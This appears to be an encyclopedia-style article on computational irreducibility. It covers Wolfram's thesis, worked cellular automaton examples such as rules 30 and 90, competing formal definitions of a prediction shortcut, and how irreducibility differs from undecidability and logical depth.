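# Computational irreducibility: when a system can be predicted only by simulating it

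## The claim that some processes must be run to be predicted

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its later states with substantially less computation than running the process takes. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, began to discuss the idea in the early 1980s and has argued ever since that the property is common in both nature and computer programs. If he is right, then even someone who knows all the rules of such a system often has to simulate it, or wait and watch, to learn what it will do.

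A planet's orbit is the standard example of a process that can be predicted without simulating it. If a single planet orbits a star with nothing else nearby, we can find its position after a million orbits by dividing the elapsed time by the length of one orbit and discarding the whole orbits. The remaining fraction fixes the position. On an elliptical path the planet speeds up near the star, so the last step requires solving Kepler's equation, which takes a few rounds of approximation. The work is practically the same for a million orbits as for one. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), counts the formula for such an orbit among the early triumphs of theoretical science and describes nearly all the great later ones as ways of finding an outcome without tracing every step.

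In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2003) gave the position of the Earth in a million years as an example of something a formula can predict without simulation. The example is slightly generous, since the other planets also pull on the Earth. Wolfram notes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that nobody has found a comparable formula for the general case of three bodies. Nobody has found one for some far simpler processes either, including some with rules that fit on one line.

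### Two rules worked by hand

The clearest examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update at once, by a fixed rule that uses only the states of nearby cells. In the simplest family, the grid is a single row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a new color to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules. Each rule is named by listing its eight outputs, from pattern 111 down to 000, and reading them as a binary number, so 01011010 is rule 90 and 00011110 is rule 30.

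In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black, and otherwise turns white. Suppose an endless white row has one black cell. After one step, the cells on either side of it turn black because each had one black neighbor, and the original cell turns white because it had none. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the pattern is now 101. At the next step, the middle cell has two black neighbors, so it stays white, and the pattern becomes 10001.

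Rule 30 treats left and right differently. If a cell or its right neighbor is black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color; if both are white, it copies its left neighbor. From one black cell this gives 111. In the next row the middle cell is black with a black cell on its left, so it turns white, and so does the cell to its right. The result is 11001. A few more steps of each:

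| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Over hundreds of steps, Rule 90 produces triangles nested inside triangles, while Rule 30 produces regular stripes along its left side and a jumble of triangles of all sizes elsewhere. Wolfram tracked the boundary between the stripes and the jumble for about 100,000 steps and found that it drifted left by roughly a quarter of a cell per step, with irregular fluctuations. The column directly below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, according to *Rule 30*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, and continues to look like a series of coin tosses.

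Rule 90 has a shortcut, meaning a method that finds the state at step t with substantially less work than carrying out the t steps. The shortcut comes from Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. The sum is odd only when one of those two numbers is odd and the other is even. Rule 90 sets each cell's color by the same rule, with odd for black and even for white. The entries of Pascal's triangle are the binomial coefficients, which have a formula, so Wolfram can give the color of any cell directly. The cell n places to the right of center on row t is black when t + n is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + n)/2) is odd.

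The coefficients on row 1,000 have up to 300 digits, but one can tell whether they are odd without computing them. A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas shows that C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000. For the cell 24 places right of center, k is 512, or 1000000000, whose only 1 lines up with a 1 in 1111101000, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 513, or 1000000001, whose last 1 lines up with a 0, so the cell is white. Finding the color of a cell on row 1,000 therefore takes a comparison of ten binary digits instead of a computation of all the rows before it, and on row 1,000,000 it takes a comparison of twenty.

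Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for rule 30. Writing both rules as arithmetic shows part of the reason. If p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells, rule 90 computes p + r and keeps only whether the sum is odd. Rule 30 does the same with p + q + r + qr. When a rule contains only sums, one can work out the influence of each starting cell separately and add the results. The product qr prevents this because it makes the effect of one cell depend on the state of another, and the expressions for later rows grow with no sign of simplifying. Without the product, rule 30 becomes rule 150, which Wolfram describes as open to a complete algebraic theory.

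A rule that contains a product can still be predictable without simulation. One example is rule 22, where a cell turns black if exactly one of the three cells is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a closed formula for the pattern that rule 22 grows from a single cell. The formula makes it possible to count the black cells on row m in about log m operations. Rule 22 is symmetric between left and right, but rule 30 is not, and it is not known whether a similar shortcut exists without that symmetry.

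### Measuring the work

To compare a prediction with the process it predicts, we need a model of computing. The standard one is the Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. A very simple Turing machine adds 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0. When it reaches a 0 or passes the left end of the number, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011, it changes three digits and leaves 1100.

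Running time is the number of elementary steps a computation takes, and how fast that number grows is usually what matters. The notation O(f(n)) covers any running time that stays below some constant multiple of f(n) once n is large. Adding one to an n-digit number takes O(n) steps. Filling in n rows of rule 30 takes O(n²) cell updates, so a million rows take about a trillion updates. The digit comparison for rule 90 takes O(log n). The number n takes only about log n digits to write down, so a predictor that receives those digits and then runs for n steps takes exponentially long relative to the length of its input.

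A system is universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting state. A laptop is universal, leaving aside its limited memory. So is rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules. The proof shows how to build a known universal system from the localized structures in rule 110's patterns. Rule 30 shows no such structures. Wolfram expects it to be universal, but nobody has proved it.

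The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, regardless of how long the program takes to run. For a record of a million coin tosses, that program is almost certainly about as long as the record. The first million cells of rule 30's center column look just as disorderly, but a few lines of code can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Computing those cells by the direct method still takes on the order of a trillion updates. Irreducibility concerns the amount of computation needed, so a process with a very short description may still allow no quick prediction.

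### Wolfram's claim in 1985 and 2002

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that if a physical system can act as a universal computer, there is no shortcut to predicting it. Simulating a system step by step always works, but he reasoned that a shorter calculation must use more sophisticated computations than the system itself can perform. Computers are also physical systems, and no physically realizable computer is more capable than a universal one.

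Wolfram's paper argued that irreducible systems are common, and that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule." Physicists already knew how to build universal computers from electric circuits, hard spheres bouncing among obstacles and networks of chemical reactions, but Wolfram called these constructions "arcane" and granted that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only in them. The paper supported its broader claim more loosely, by pointing out that scientists study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search and know few shortcuts for them. One figure shows seven cellular automaton patterns, and its caption marks the last four as "probably" irreducible.

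Wolfram stated the claim more firmly in his 2002 book. He wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself." Repetitive or nested behavior, like that of rule 90, is always reducible, but he held that behavior is irreducible in "practically all other cases." The larger change was that he now derived the claim from a general law, the Principle of Computational Equivalence.

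Under the Principle, any process that follows definite rules is a computation, whether the rules come from a programmer or from physics. Wolfram claims that almost all processes "that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of ..." On this view, there is a single highest level of sophistication, and nearly everything that looks complicated has reached it. Wolfram extends this to processes that begin from very simple states, such as one black cell. This goes well beyond universality, since a universal system may need an elaborate starting state before it computes anything interesting.

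All this is a hypothesis. In *The Principle of Computational Equivalence* (chapter 12 of the book), Wolfram introduces it as a "bold hypothesis" and also describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. That mixture makes it awkward to test. The statement includes no measure of sophistication and no rule for deciding when behavior is obviously simple.

### Three theses that need different support

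Wolfram's statements combine three distinct claims. The existence thesis is that some processes are irreducible. The prevalence thesis is that most processes that look complex are irreducible. The derivation thesis is that the prevalence thesis follows from the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Someone could accept the existence thesis and doubt the other two, or find the prevalence thesis plausible because of many examples but think the derivation fails.

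Wolfram argues that irreducible processes exist because a universal system can emulate any other system, including any machine built to outrun it. A machine that could always outrun the universal system would therefore have to outrun itself, which is impossible. But this argument leaves out the time that emulation takes. Suppose a universal machine idles for one step before its first useful step, two before its second, three before its third, and so on. It is still universal, but in a million steps it does only about 1,400 steps of useful work, and a predictor that skips the idling easily outruns it. Universality alone therefore does not rule out a shortcut, and a sound version of the argument has to account for running times.

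The prevalence thesis has exceptions. Wolfram Science, the book's online edition, shows a cellular automaton with ten colors whose pattern looks complex but is reducible. Its rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2. The rule is local, since it doubles each digit, keeps the last figure of the result, and adds one if the digit to the right is 5 or more. But repeated squaring reaches row 1,000 in fourteen multiplications instead of a thousand doublings. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* takes "practically all" to cover cases that arise naturally or from a simple rule system, and to exclude artificially constructed ones. Whether doubling a decimal number is artificial seems to be a matter of taste, and such a flexible exception makes the thesis hard to refute with any single example. The serious evidence for it has to come from particular processes for which every attempt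 to find a shortcut has failed.

The derivation from the Principle looks like the weakest part of the argument. Wolfram reasons that a predictor can outrun a system only if it is more sophisticated than that system, and that the Principle rules this out. But if equivalent sophistication means the ability to carry out the same computations, one system might still need fewer steps than another, and a shortcut is a saving in steps. Wolfram concedes much of this in discussing rule 30, noting that a proof of universality would not show how long a particular result takes to compute from a particular starting state. On that reading, the Principle could be true even if the center column of rule 30 had a fast formula. The derivation needs a version of the Principle that covers running time.

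Faster hardware does not affect any of the three theses, because it reduces the hours a computation takes but not the number of steps. A computer a thousand times faster fills in only about 32 times as many rows of rule 30 in the same time, because the work grows with the square of the number of rows. Carrying out several steps at once does not help much either. A cell's color two steps ahead depends on five cells, so a rule that jumps two steps needs a table of 32 entries instead of 8, and one that jumps ten steps needs more than two million. Wolfram argues more generally that the extra complication of such a rule may cancel the saving, and that reducibility usually has a far more dramatic effect, as with the twenty digits that stand in for a million steps. The phrase "almost as many steps" leaves unclear how large a saving, in the wide range between tenfold and that one, counts as a shortcut.

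## Defining a shortcut exactly

Wolfram's phrase "almost as many steps" is too vague to use in a proof. The simplest way to make it precise is to drop the "almost", as Gorard (2018) does in calling a computation reducible if another machine can do it in fewer steps. Under this definition, the linear speed-up theorem makes nearly every long computation reducible. For any Turing machine that needs f(n) steps on inputs of length n, and any fraction ε > 0, however small, some other machine, possibly with more tapes, gives the same answers in εf(n) + n steps.

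The faster machine uses a larger alphabet. Suppose each of its symbols stands for a block of a hundred cells on the original tape. The machine reads the block under its head and the blocks on either side, looks up in its instruction table what the original machine would do over the next hundred steps, and writes the result, in fewer than ten moves. It spends the extra n steps reading the input and packing it into blocks. The instruction table is enormous but finite, and building it requires no insight into the computation. A cellular automaton rule that jumps several steps at once works the same way. A useful definition therefore has to ignore constant factors and compare rates of growth.

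*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) takes that approach. Its definition requires that, for almost all starting states, any prediction of step t takes time at least proportional to t. This deals with constant factors but is too weak. Row t of rule 90 has 2t + 1 cells, so writing it down takes time proportional to t, and rule 90 would count as irreducible even though it has a shortcut. The definition has to compare the prediction's running time with the simulation's, which for an elementary rule is about t² cell updates. A shortcut that predicts a whole row can at most reduce the time from order t² to order t.

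A difference of that size can also come from the choice of machine. Checking whether a string of length l reads the same backward takes about l² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and about l steps with two tapes. Simulating n rows of an elementary rule takes about n² steps with two tapes but about n³ with one, because the head has to travel between the old row and the new one for every cell. Further tapes help little, since a one-tape machine can reproduce a many-tape machine's work in at most about the square of the time. Wolfram observes that, at the level of exponential growth, different computers and languages do a given computation at rather similar rates. The savings available on a row of rule 30 are much smaller, so a definition has to specify the kind of machine.

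The definition must also rule out stored answers. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that the fastest program for any particular result is one that prints it. Someone who has run rule 30 for a million rows and stored them can look up any of those rows faster than simulating it. Such a table covers only finitely many rows, so the definition has to concern a single program that receives n and produces the nth state for every n. Another remedy is to limit the size of the competing programs. Wolfram, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, enumerates small Turing machines and finds computations that no other machine in the class does faster, which proves that these computations are irreducible relative to that class only.

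Zwirn and Delahaye reject an alternative definition, under which a process is irreducible if every program for its nth state must pass through all the earlier states. They point out that a program could pass through slightly altered versions of those states and correct the last one. For example, rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white exchanged, so a program could compute a row of rule 30 by running rule 135 from a single white cell on a black row and swapping the colors of the final row. It would never write down an earlier row of rule 30, but nobody would call it a shortcut. The difficulty is to say how much a program may alter the earlier states and still count as passing through them.

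### From complexity to running time to path

Zwirn and Delahaye work mostly with elementary rules started from one black cell. They call a program a simulation if, on the way to row n, it writes out all the earlier rows in order. For some rules, such as 90 and 158, the simulation takes about n² steps and a direct method takes about n. For others, such as rules 30 and 110, the simulation also takes about n² steps and nobody knows a faster method, so these are the rules a definition might count as irreducible. (Their summary table prints rule 90 beside rule 110 in this group, where the text clearly means rule 30.)

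Their first attempt uses Kolmogorov complexity. It requires the complexity of the nth row to exceed that of the number n by some constant, on the reasoning that an irreducible automaton never settles down, so its current row shows how long it has run. But this is also true of rule 254, which only adds a black cell at each end of a black block, because the number of steps can be worked out from the block's length. The test could hardly have worked for any rule. A program that contains n and the rule can always print row n, so the row is never more complex than n by more than a fixed amount. If n can be worked out from the row's length, the row is never much less complex than n either, so the test cannot distinguish rule 30 from rule 254. The test also fails for processes whose states are single bits, since the complexity of a single bit cannot grow.

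Zwirn and Delahaye then try two definitions based on logical depth, and reject them because they allow a different program for each state. Their fourth definition returns to running time, and counts an elementary rule as irreducible if no program can compute row n, for every n, in time that grows more slowly than n². Rule 90 does not qualify, and the definition seems to capture what a forecaster would want to know. Zwirn and Delahaye still find it incomplete, because a program might take n² steps by an entirely different method, and they want irreducibility to mean that one has to follow roughly the same path as the system.

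Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition therefore concerns the data a program produces while it runs. They call a program an approximation of a simulation if, on input n, it produces a series of data r₁, r₂, and so on up to rₙ, and a fixed recovery program can turn r₁ into row 1, r₂ into row 2, and so on, with little computation. A rule is irreducible if every program that computes its nth row for all n is an approximation of a simulation.

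The result depends on how long the recovery may take. In the 2011 paper, the time to recover row i must grow more slowly than S(i)/i, where S(i) is the time the most efficient simulation takes to reach row i. Recovery must therefore be much faster than the average step from one row to the next. For rule 30, S(i) is about i², so the recovery time must grow more slowly than i. But row i has 2i + 1 cells, and a recovery program that swaps all their colors needs about 2i steps. The program that runs rule 30 in reversed colors therefore seems to fail the test, which would make rule 30 count as reducible.

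Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosened the bound after Serge Grigorieff supplied a counterexample to the original definition. Recovering state i may now take up to a constant multiple of T(i)/i, where T(i) is the time the fastest possible program takes to compute state i. If rule 30 has no shortcut, this limit is a multiple of i, which is enough time to swap the colors. Zwirn notes that any tighter bound would be useless for such automata, because the recovery program would not have time to write out the row.

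### Why irreducibility in this sense rules out faster prediction

Suppose a process is irreducible by the revised definition, and let M be any program that computes its nth state. By assumption, M produces the data r₁, r₂ and so on. We can build a second program, M′, that runs M but pauses at each new piece of data to recover the corresponding state and write it down. M′ writes every state in order, so it is a simulation.

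The recoveries add at most a constant times T(1)/1 + T(2)/2 + … + T(n)/n steps. If T(n) is n², this sum is 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n²/2. Zwirn shows that the sum stays below a constant multiple of T(n) whenever T is convex, meaning that its growth rate never falls, and T grows at least as fast as log n. The fastest program takes about T(n) steps, so M needs at least about that many, and M′ takes at most a constant multiple of M's time. Since M′ is a simulation, it cannot be faster than the most efficient simulation. M can therefore be faster than the most efficient simulation by at most a constant factor.

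For example, if rule 30 is irreducible in this sense, the proof rules out a program that finds row n in n^1.5 steps. With such a program, recovering row i could take at most about √i steps, so all the recoveries together would take about n^1.5 steps. M′ would then write all n rows in about n^1.5 steps, which is impossible because they contain about n² cells.

The proof works only in one direction. A process might have no faster program and still fail the definition, because some equally slow program takes a different path. The proof also assumes that a fastest program exists, which is not true of every computation. Wolfram notes that theorists have known since the mid-1960s of computations that can be sped up without limit. Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem gives problems for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn regards these problems as artificial and restricts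 the definition to functions that have a fastest program. For cellular automata, Zwirn argues that writing n rows takes at least about n² steps. This shows that a most efficient simulation exists, but the existence of a fastest direct method for rule 30 remains an assumption.

Zwirn also distinguishes a strong version of the definition, which requires programs to follow the path for every n, from a weaker one, which requires it only for infinitely many n. Putting a 1 after every term of a strongly irreducible sequence makes every second term of the new sequence trivial to predict but leaves the others as hard as before, so the strong version excludes the new sequence.

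### Testing the proposed examples

Zwirn and Delahaye end with a list of possible irreducible functions: 2ⁿ written in base 10, n!, the nth prime, the logistic map with a limited number of digits, and rules 30 and 110. Comparing running times rules out several of them.

The ten-color automaton in the previous section produces the powers of 2 in base 10. The base matters because in binary 2ⁿ is just a 1 followed by n zeros. Listing all the powers up to 2ⁿ takes about n² steps, since each has about 0.3 digits more than the one before. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ without computing most of the earlier powers. The numbers double in length with each squaring, so the last multiplication takes about as many operations as all the earlier ones combined. Modern methods multiply two n-digit numbers in at most about n log n operations. For n equal to a million, n log n is about 20 million, while the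 full list of powers contains about 150 billion digits. By the theorem, no irreducible function allows a saving of that kind, so 2ⁿ is not irreducible, even under the weaker version of the definition.

Factorials fail for a similar reason. The obvious way to compute n! is to multiply by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on, which passes through every earlier factorial. Another method splits the numbers from 1 to n into two halves, finds the product of each half in the same way, and multiplies the two products. For 8! this gives 24 × 1,680 = 40,320. The number 24 is 4!, but 5!, 6! and 7! never appear. Both methods use the same number of multiplications, but the second mostly multiplies numbers of similar length, for which fast multiplication algorithms save the most work. It takes about n(log n)³ operations. A list of every factorial up to 1,000,000! would contain more than two trillion digits.

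The nth prime can be found without finding all the earlier primes, because primes can be counted without identifying each one. To count the primes up to 30, start with 30 and subtract the 15 multiples of 2, the 10 multiples of 3 and the 6 multiples of 5. This subtracts some numbers more than once, so add back the 5 multiples of 6, the 3 multiples of 10 and the 2 multiples of 15. Then subtract 1 for 30 itself, which has been removed three times and restored three times. This leaves eight numbers. Leaving out 1 and putting back 2, 3 and 5 gives ten primes, seven of which the method never identified. Refinements of this method count the primes up to x in about x^(2/3) steps. The nth prime can then be found by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, using a new count each time. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes about n^(2/3) steps, while listing the first n primes takes at least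 n.

The logistic map sends a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). If "a limited number of digits" means rounding each result to a fixed number of digits, only finitely many values are possible. The sequence must eventually repeat, so a finite table is enough to answer the question for every n. If only the starting number has limited digits and the arithmetic is exact, the number of digits doubles at each step. The last value is then about as long as all the earlier ones combined, so a direct method could save little time even if it skipped every intermediate value.

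Rules 30 and 110 have no known shortcut, so running time does not exclude them, but the requirement about the path may. A program can fill in the same triangle of cells diagonal by diagonal instead of row by row, starting with the left edge of the pattern and following it down to row n. Each cell on the next diagonal depends on the preceding cell of that diagonal and on one cell from each of the two diagonals before it. The program can therefore erase older diagonals as it goes, and it produces the final row one cell at a time from left to right. It makes about the same n² updates as the ordinary simulation, but it never holds a complete earlier row, and nobody knows how to rebuild row i from a few diagonals in about i steps. Read literally, the definition appears to exclude both rules just because the same work can be done in a different order. To avoid this, it would have to treat two paths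 as the same if they carry out the same updates in a different order.

Zwirn's 2013 paper revises part of the list. Zwirn now accepts that a program for 3ⁿ need not compute every earlier power, and that a program for n! can multiply the numbers in any order. The paper keeps rule 110 and adds new candidates, including counting how many of the first n words, in some fixed ordering, belong to a given set. Zwirn suggests that this generally requires testing each word separately. That cannot hold for every set, because the counting method above does much better when the words are numbers and the set is the primes.

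Another of Zwirn's candidates uses Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. It is the number of the first n starting patterns in some list that still have live cells after n steps. Zwirn argues that computing this number requires testing every pattern, and therefore passing through the counts for all smaller n. But a program could run the patterns one at a time, each for n steps, and record only which ones survive to the end, without ever counting, for example, how many of the first ten were alive after ten steps.

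Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, proposes a sequence in which each term depends more directly on the earlier ones. It is built from the decimals of an irrational number such as π (14159265...), and each term, read as a number, gives the length of the next. The first term is the first decimal, 1, so the second is the next single decimal, 4. The third is the next four decimals, 1592, and the fourth is the 1,592 decimals after that. Finding where a term begins requires knowing the lengths of all the terms before it. However, each term is so much longer than the previous ones that knowing them in advance would save almost none of the work. Zwirn acknowledges that no function has been proved irreducible in this sense and that a proof is currently out of reach.

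### Time without a path, and a path without time

According to *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), *A New Kind of Science* contains a conjecture that defines reducibility by running time alone. For a Turing machine T, let WorstTime(T, n) be its longest running time on inputs of length up to n on which it halts. T is reducible if some machine U gives the same outputs and WorstTime(U, n)/WorstTime(T, n) tends to zero as n grows. Wolfram conjectures that the proportion of machines that are reducible tends to zero as the number of internal states increases.

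This is the prevalence thesis in a form that someone could prove or refute. Because the ratio has to tend to zero, neither a constant speed-up nor a table of finitely many answers makes a machine reducible. But the conjecture also covers very simple machines. A machine that always changes one symbol and halts within ten steps counts as irreducible, since no other machine can be more than ten times as fast. The conjecture could therefore be true largely because of trivial machines. It also concerns only the slowest input of each length, so an irreducible machine might still have shortcuts for most inputs.

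Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, keep the requirement on the path but drop the time limit. They imagine a cook in a deterministic world who chooses breakfast partly from memories of his late wife. Researchers scan his apartment the night before and simulate it on a computer locked in a safe. The simulation may well finish after breakfast, but Krumm and Müller think the delay is irrelevant to whether the cook is the source of his choice. They ask whether any successful simulation must contain a counterpart of those memories, and they call this property computational sourcehood. They conjecture that for a large class of machines, any universal machine that reproduces the output must, on most inputs, pass through copies of the original machine's states. The conjecture covers slow simulations as well as fast ones, and they note that it also rules out any essential speed-up.

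To make this precise, they have to say when one machine contains a copy of another's state. A simple function should be able to read off the copy, but they find no satisfactory meaning for "simple". Suppose it means running in time proportional to the length of the tape. A clock machine that only adds a mark to its tape at every step has t marks after t steps, so a reading function has time to run any other machine for t steps while it goes through the marks. The clock would then count as simulating every other machine. Zwirn's definition avoids this problem because its recovery program gets only about 1/i of the time needed to compute state i, which is too little to compute the state from scratch.

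Krumm and Müller's other example does affect Zwirn's definition. They describe a universal machine that simulates another step by step but keeps all except one or two cells of its working tape encrypted. It decrypts a cell when the head arrives and encrypts it again when the head leaves, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. The machine follows the original path exactly, but no quick function can read the states off its tape. Zwirn's definition covers every program for a function, however slow, so one program that stores its states this way could disqualify the function. Limiting the definition to programs about as fast as the simulation would exclude this program, and the theorem would still hold because any program faster than the simulation would still be covered. It would not exclude the diagonal program, which is as fast as the ordinary one. Krumm and Müller suggest replacing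 the simplicity requirement with a requirement to preserve structure, so that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the simulation, but they do not define this exactly.

For prediction, only running time matters. A program that gets the right answer faster than simulation is a shortcut, whatever steps it takes. The steps matter if one wants to know whether every way of reaching the answer has to reproduce the process itself.

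| Definition | Must a rival take as long? | Must it follow the same path? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorard | Yes, with every step counted | No |
| *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* | At least in proportion to the number of steps predicted | No |
| Zwirn and Delahaye, fourth attempt | Yes, up to a constant factor | No |
| Wolfram's conjecture, as given in *A Dissection of NKS* | Yes, up to a constant factor, on the slowest inputs | No |
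| Zwirn, strong version | Yes, as a consequence of the path | Yes, approximately |
| Krumm and Müller | Yes, apart from inessential savings, as a consequence of the path | Yes, on most inputs, however slow the rival |

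## How irreducibility differs from undecidability, logical depth and chaos

A system can be hard to predict for reasons other than the amount of computation it takes to run. Some questions about its future may be undecidable, meaning that no general algorithm can answer them. The system may also be chaotic, so that even tiny errors in what we know about its starting state grow. Both properties are easy to confuse with irreducibility, as is logical depth, which measures how much computation an object shows evidence of.

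### Undecidable questions about computable states

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input.

Suppose a program H could solve the halting problem. Given any program P and any input x, H would output "yes" after a finite time if P halts on x, and "no" if it does not. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". Suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "yes", but then D loops forever. If D never halts, H must have output "no", but then D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. Textbooks usually credit this result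 to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, although *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines whether this is correct.

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not rule out finding a program's state at step t, which we can do by running the program for t steps. If the program halts, running it for long enough will show that too. But no algorithm can compute, for every program and input, a limit on how many steps the program could take before halting, if it halts at all. With such a limit, we could run any program up to it, conclude that a program still running will never halt, and so solve the halting problem.

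Every universal system inherits this undecidability, because it can be set up to run any program, and no general method can tell whether it will ever reach the pattern that stands for halting. But this does not make the system irreducible. For example, a universal machine can be padded with idle steps that double in number after each useful step, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. Whether it eventually halts is still undecidable, but only 18 of its first million steps are useful, so a predictor that skips the idle ones needs exponentially fewer steps than the machine.

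Irreducibility does not imply undecidability either. A program that fills in n rows of rule 30, outputs the center cell and stops always halts after about n² updates. If there is no shortcut to that cell, predicting the output requires simulating the program, even though we know in advance how long it will run. Repeated squaring modulo a composite number, which cryptographers believe has no shortcut, also takes a known number of steps. Both examples depend on conjectures, but Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that some functions can be computed in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n².

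The same distinction appears in ordinary arithmetic. In *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms*, Istrate, Prunescu and Shunia (2026) study formulas with a fixed number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions with remainder and exponentiations. We can compute such a formula's value for any whole number, but they prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether its value is ever 0. They also construct a single formula that gives the configuration of any Turing machine after n steps, using the same number of arithmetic operations for every n.

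Evaluating the formula for Turing machines takes far more work than running the machine, because the numbers inside the formula are enormous. A smaller formula from the same paper shows how this happens. It computes the binomial coefficient C(a, b) by dividing (2ᵃ + 1)ᵃ by 2ᵃᵇ, dropping the fraction, and taking the remainder on division by 2ᵃ. For C(4, 2), 17⁴ is 83,521, dividing by 256 and dropping the fraction gives 326, and the remainder on division by 16 is 6, the correct value. For C(1000, 500), the same few steps involve a number with a million binary digits. The formula for Turing machines uses a number with a separate block of digits for every candidate solution of an equation that encodes the machine's history. A closed formula is a shortcut only if evaluating it takes few operations on individual digits, as with the formula for rule 90.

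In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably. They find Wolfram's definition loose, since running times are hard to compare across machines. "For lack of a better choice", they adopt a weaker definition that calls a system irreducible if no finite computation can predict its behavior as the number of steps goes to infinity. This definition was easier to apply because several of the automata they studied were known to be universal, and therefore undecidable, while nobody had proved any of them irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

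However, the weaker definition is unrelated to the work needed to reach step one million. Israeli and Goldenfeld also state that finding the state of an undecidable system after a million steps takes a million steps or an equivalent computation, but the padded machine is a counterexample. They call a system predictable if it, or a simplified large-scale description of it, is decidable, even though a decidable description may still take a lot of computation to run forward.

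### Moore's undecidable particle

Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that even the motion of a single particle can be undecidable. He started with the horseshoe map, which he calls "chaotic, but not complex." The map stretches a region of the plane, folds it and lays it back over itself. Each point that never leaves the region corresponds to a sequence of 0s and 1s, endless in both directions, with a mark at one position. Applying the map moves the mark one place along. To find the digit i places from the mark after t steps, we can look up the digit i + t places from the mark at the start.

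Moore then altered the rule to make what he calls a generalized shift. The map first replaces a few digits around the mark, then moves the mark left or right. The original digits determine both the replacement and the movement. The head of a Turing machine does the same to its tape, so a generalized shift can carry out any computation. Moore described how a particle bouncing among a finite number of mirrors, some of them parabolic, could follow such a rule, with the digits of its position serving as the tape. Whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then undecidable, even for someone who knows exactly where it started.

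Moore concluded that there is no way to "jump ahead" in such a system, and he identified this with Wolfram's computational irreducibility. His proof shows only that no general method can rule out the particle entering the region later, however long it has stayed out. It does not show that finding the particle's position at step t takes about t steps of work. If the particle followed the padded machine, whether it ever enters the region would still be undecidable, but its position at step t would be very easy to compute without simulating every step.

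Physicists have since constructed other undecidable models, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum material, whether exciting it out of its lowest energy state requires some minimum amount of energy. In 2021 Eva Miranda and colleagues described a flowing liquid in which it is undecidable whether the current will ever carry a floating object to a given place. All these models contain something infinite, such as an endless grid of atoms or a position specified to infinitely many digits.

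Any question about the future of a deterministic system with finitely many states is decidable in principle, because the system must eventually repeat a state and we can run it until it does. But this may take an impractical amount of work. A ring of 100 black or white cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and may go through a large share of them before it repeats one.

### Logical depth as evidence of computation

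Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced logical depth to describe objects that could hardly have arisen without a long history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he gives the example of a fossil, which is plausible only as a product of long evolution. An old rock is usually not deep, even if its isotopes reveal its age, because a computer could reproduce its uneventful history quickly.

The simplest definition of depth for a string of digits would be the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. This definition is unstable because a program only a few bits longer might run much faster. Bennett therefore uses two numbers in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. In other words, any quick explanation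 of the string contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions. Antunes and colleagues show that a slight change in s can change a string's depth drastically.

A record of a million coin tosses is shallow because a program that contains the record and prints it is fast and, like the record itself, cannot be compressed much. A million zeros are also shallow, since a short loop prints them quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. A program that contains these digits and prints them is fast but highly compressible, so it does not make the string shallow. The known short programs all have to compute the digits. Bennett notes that nobody has proved this string deep. Modern methods find the first n digits of π in about n(log n)³ operations, which limits how deep the string can be.

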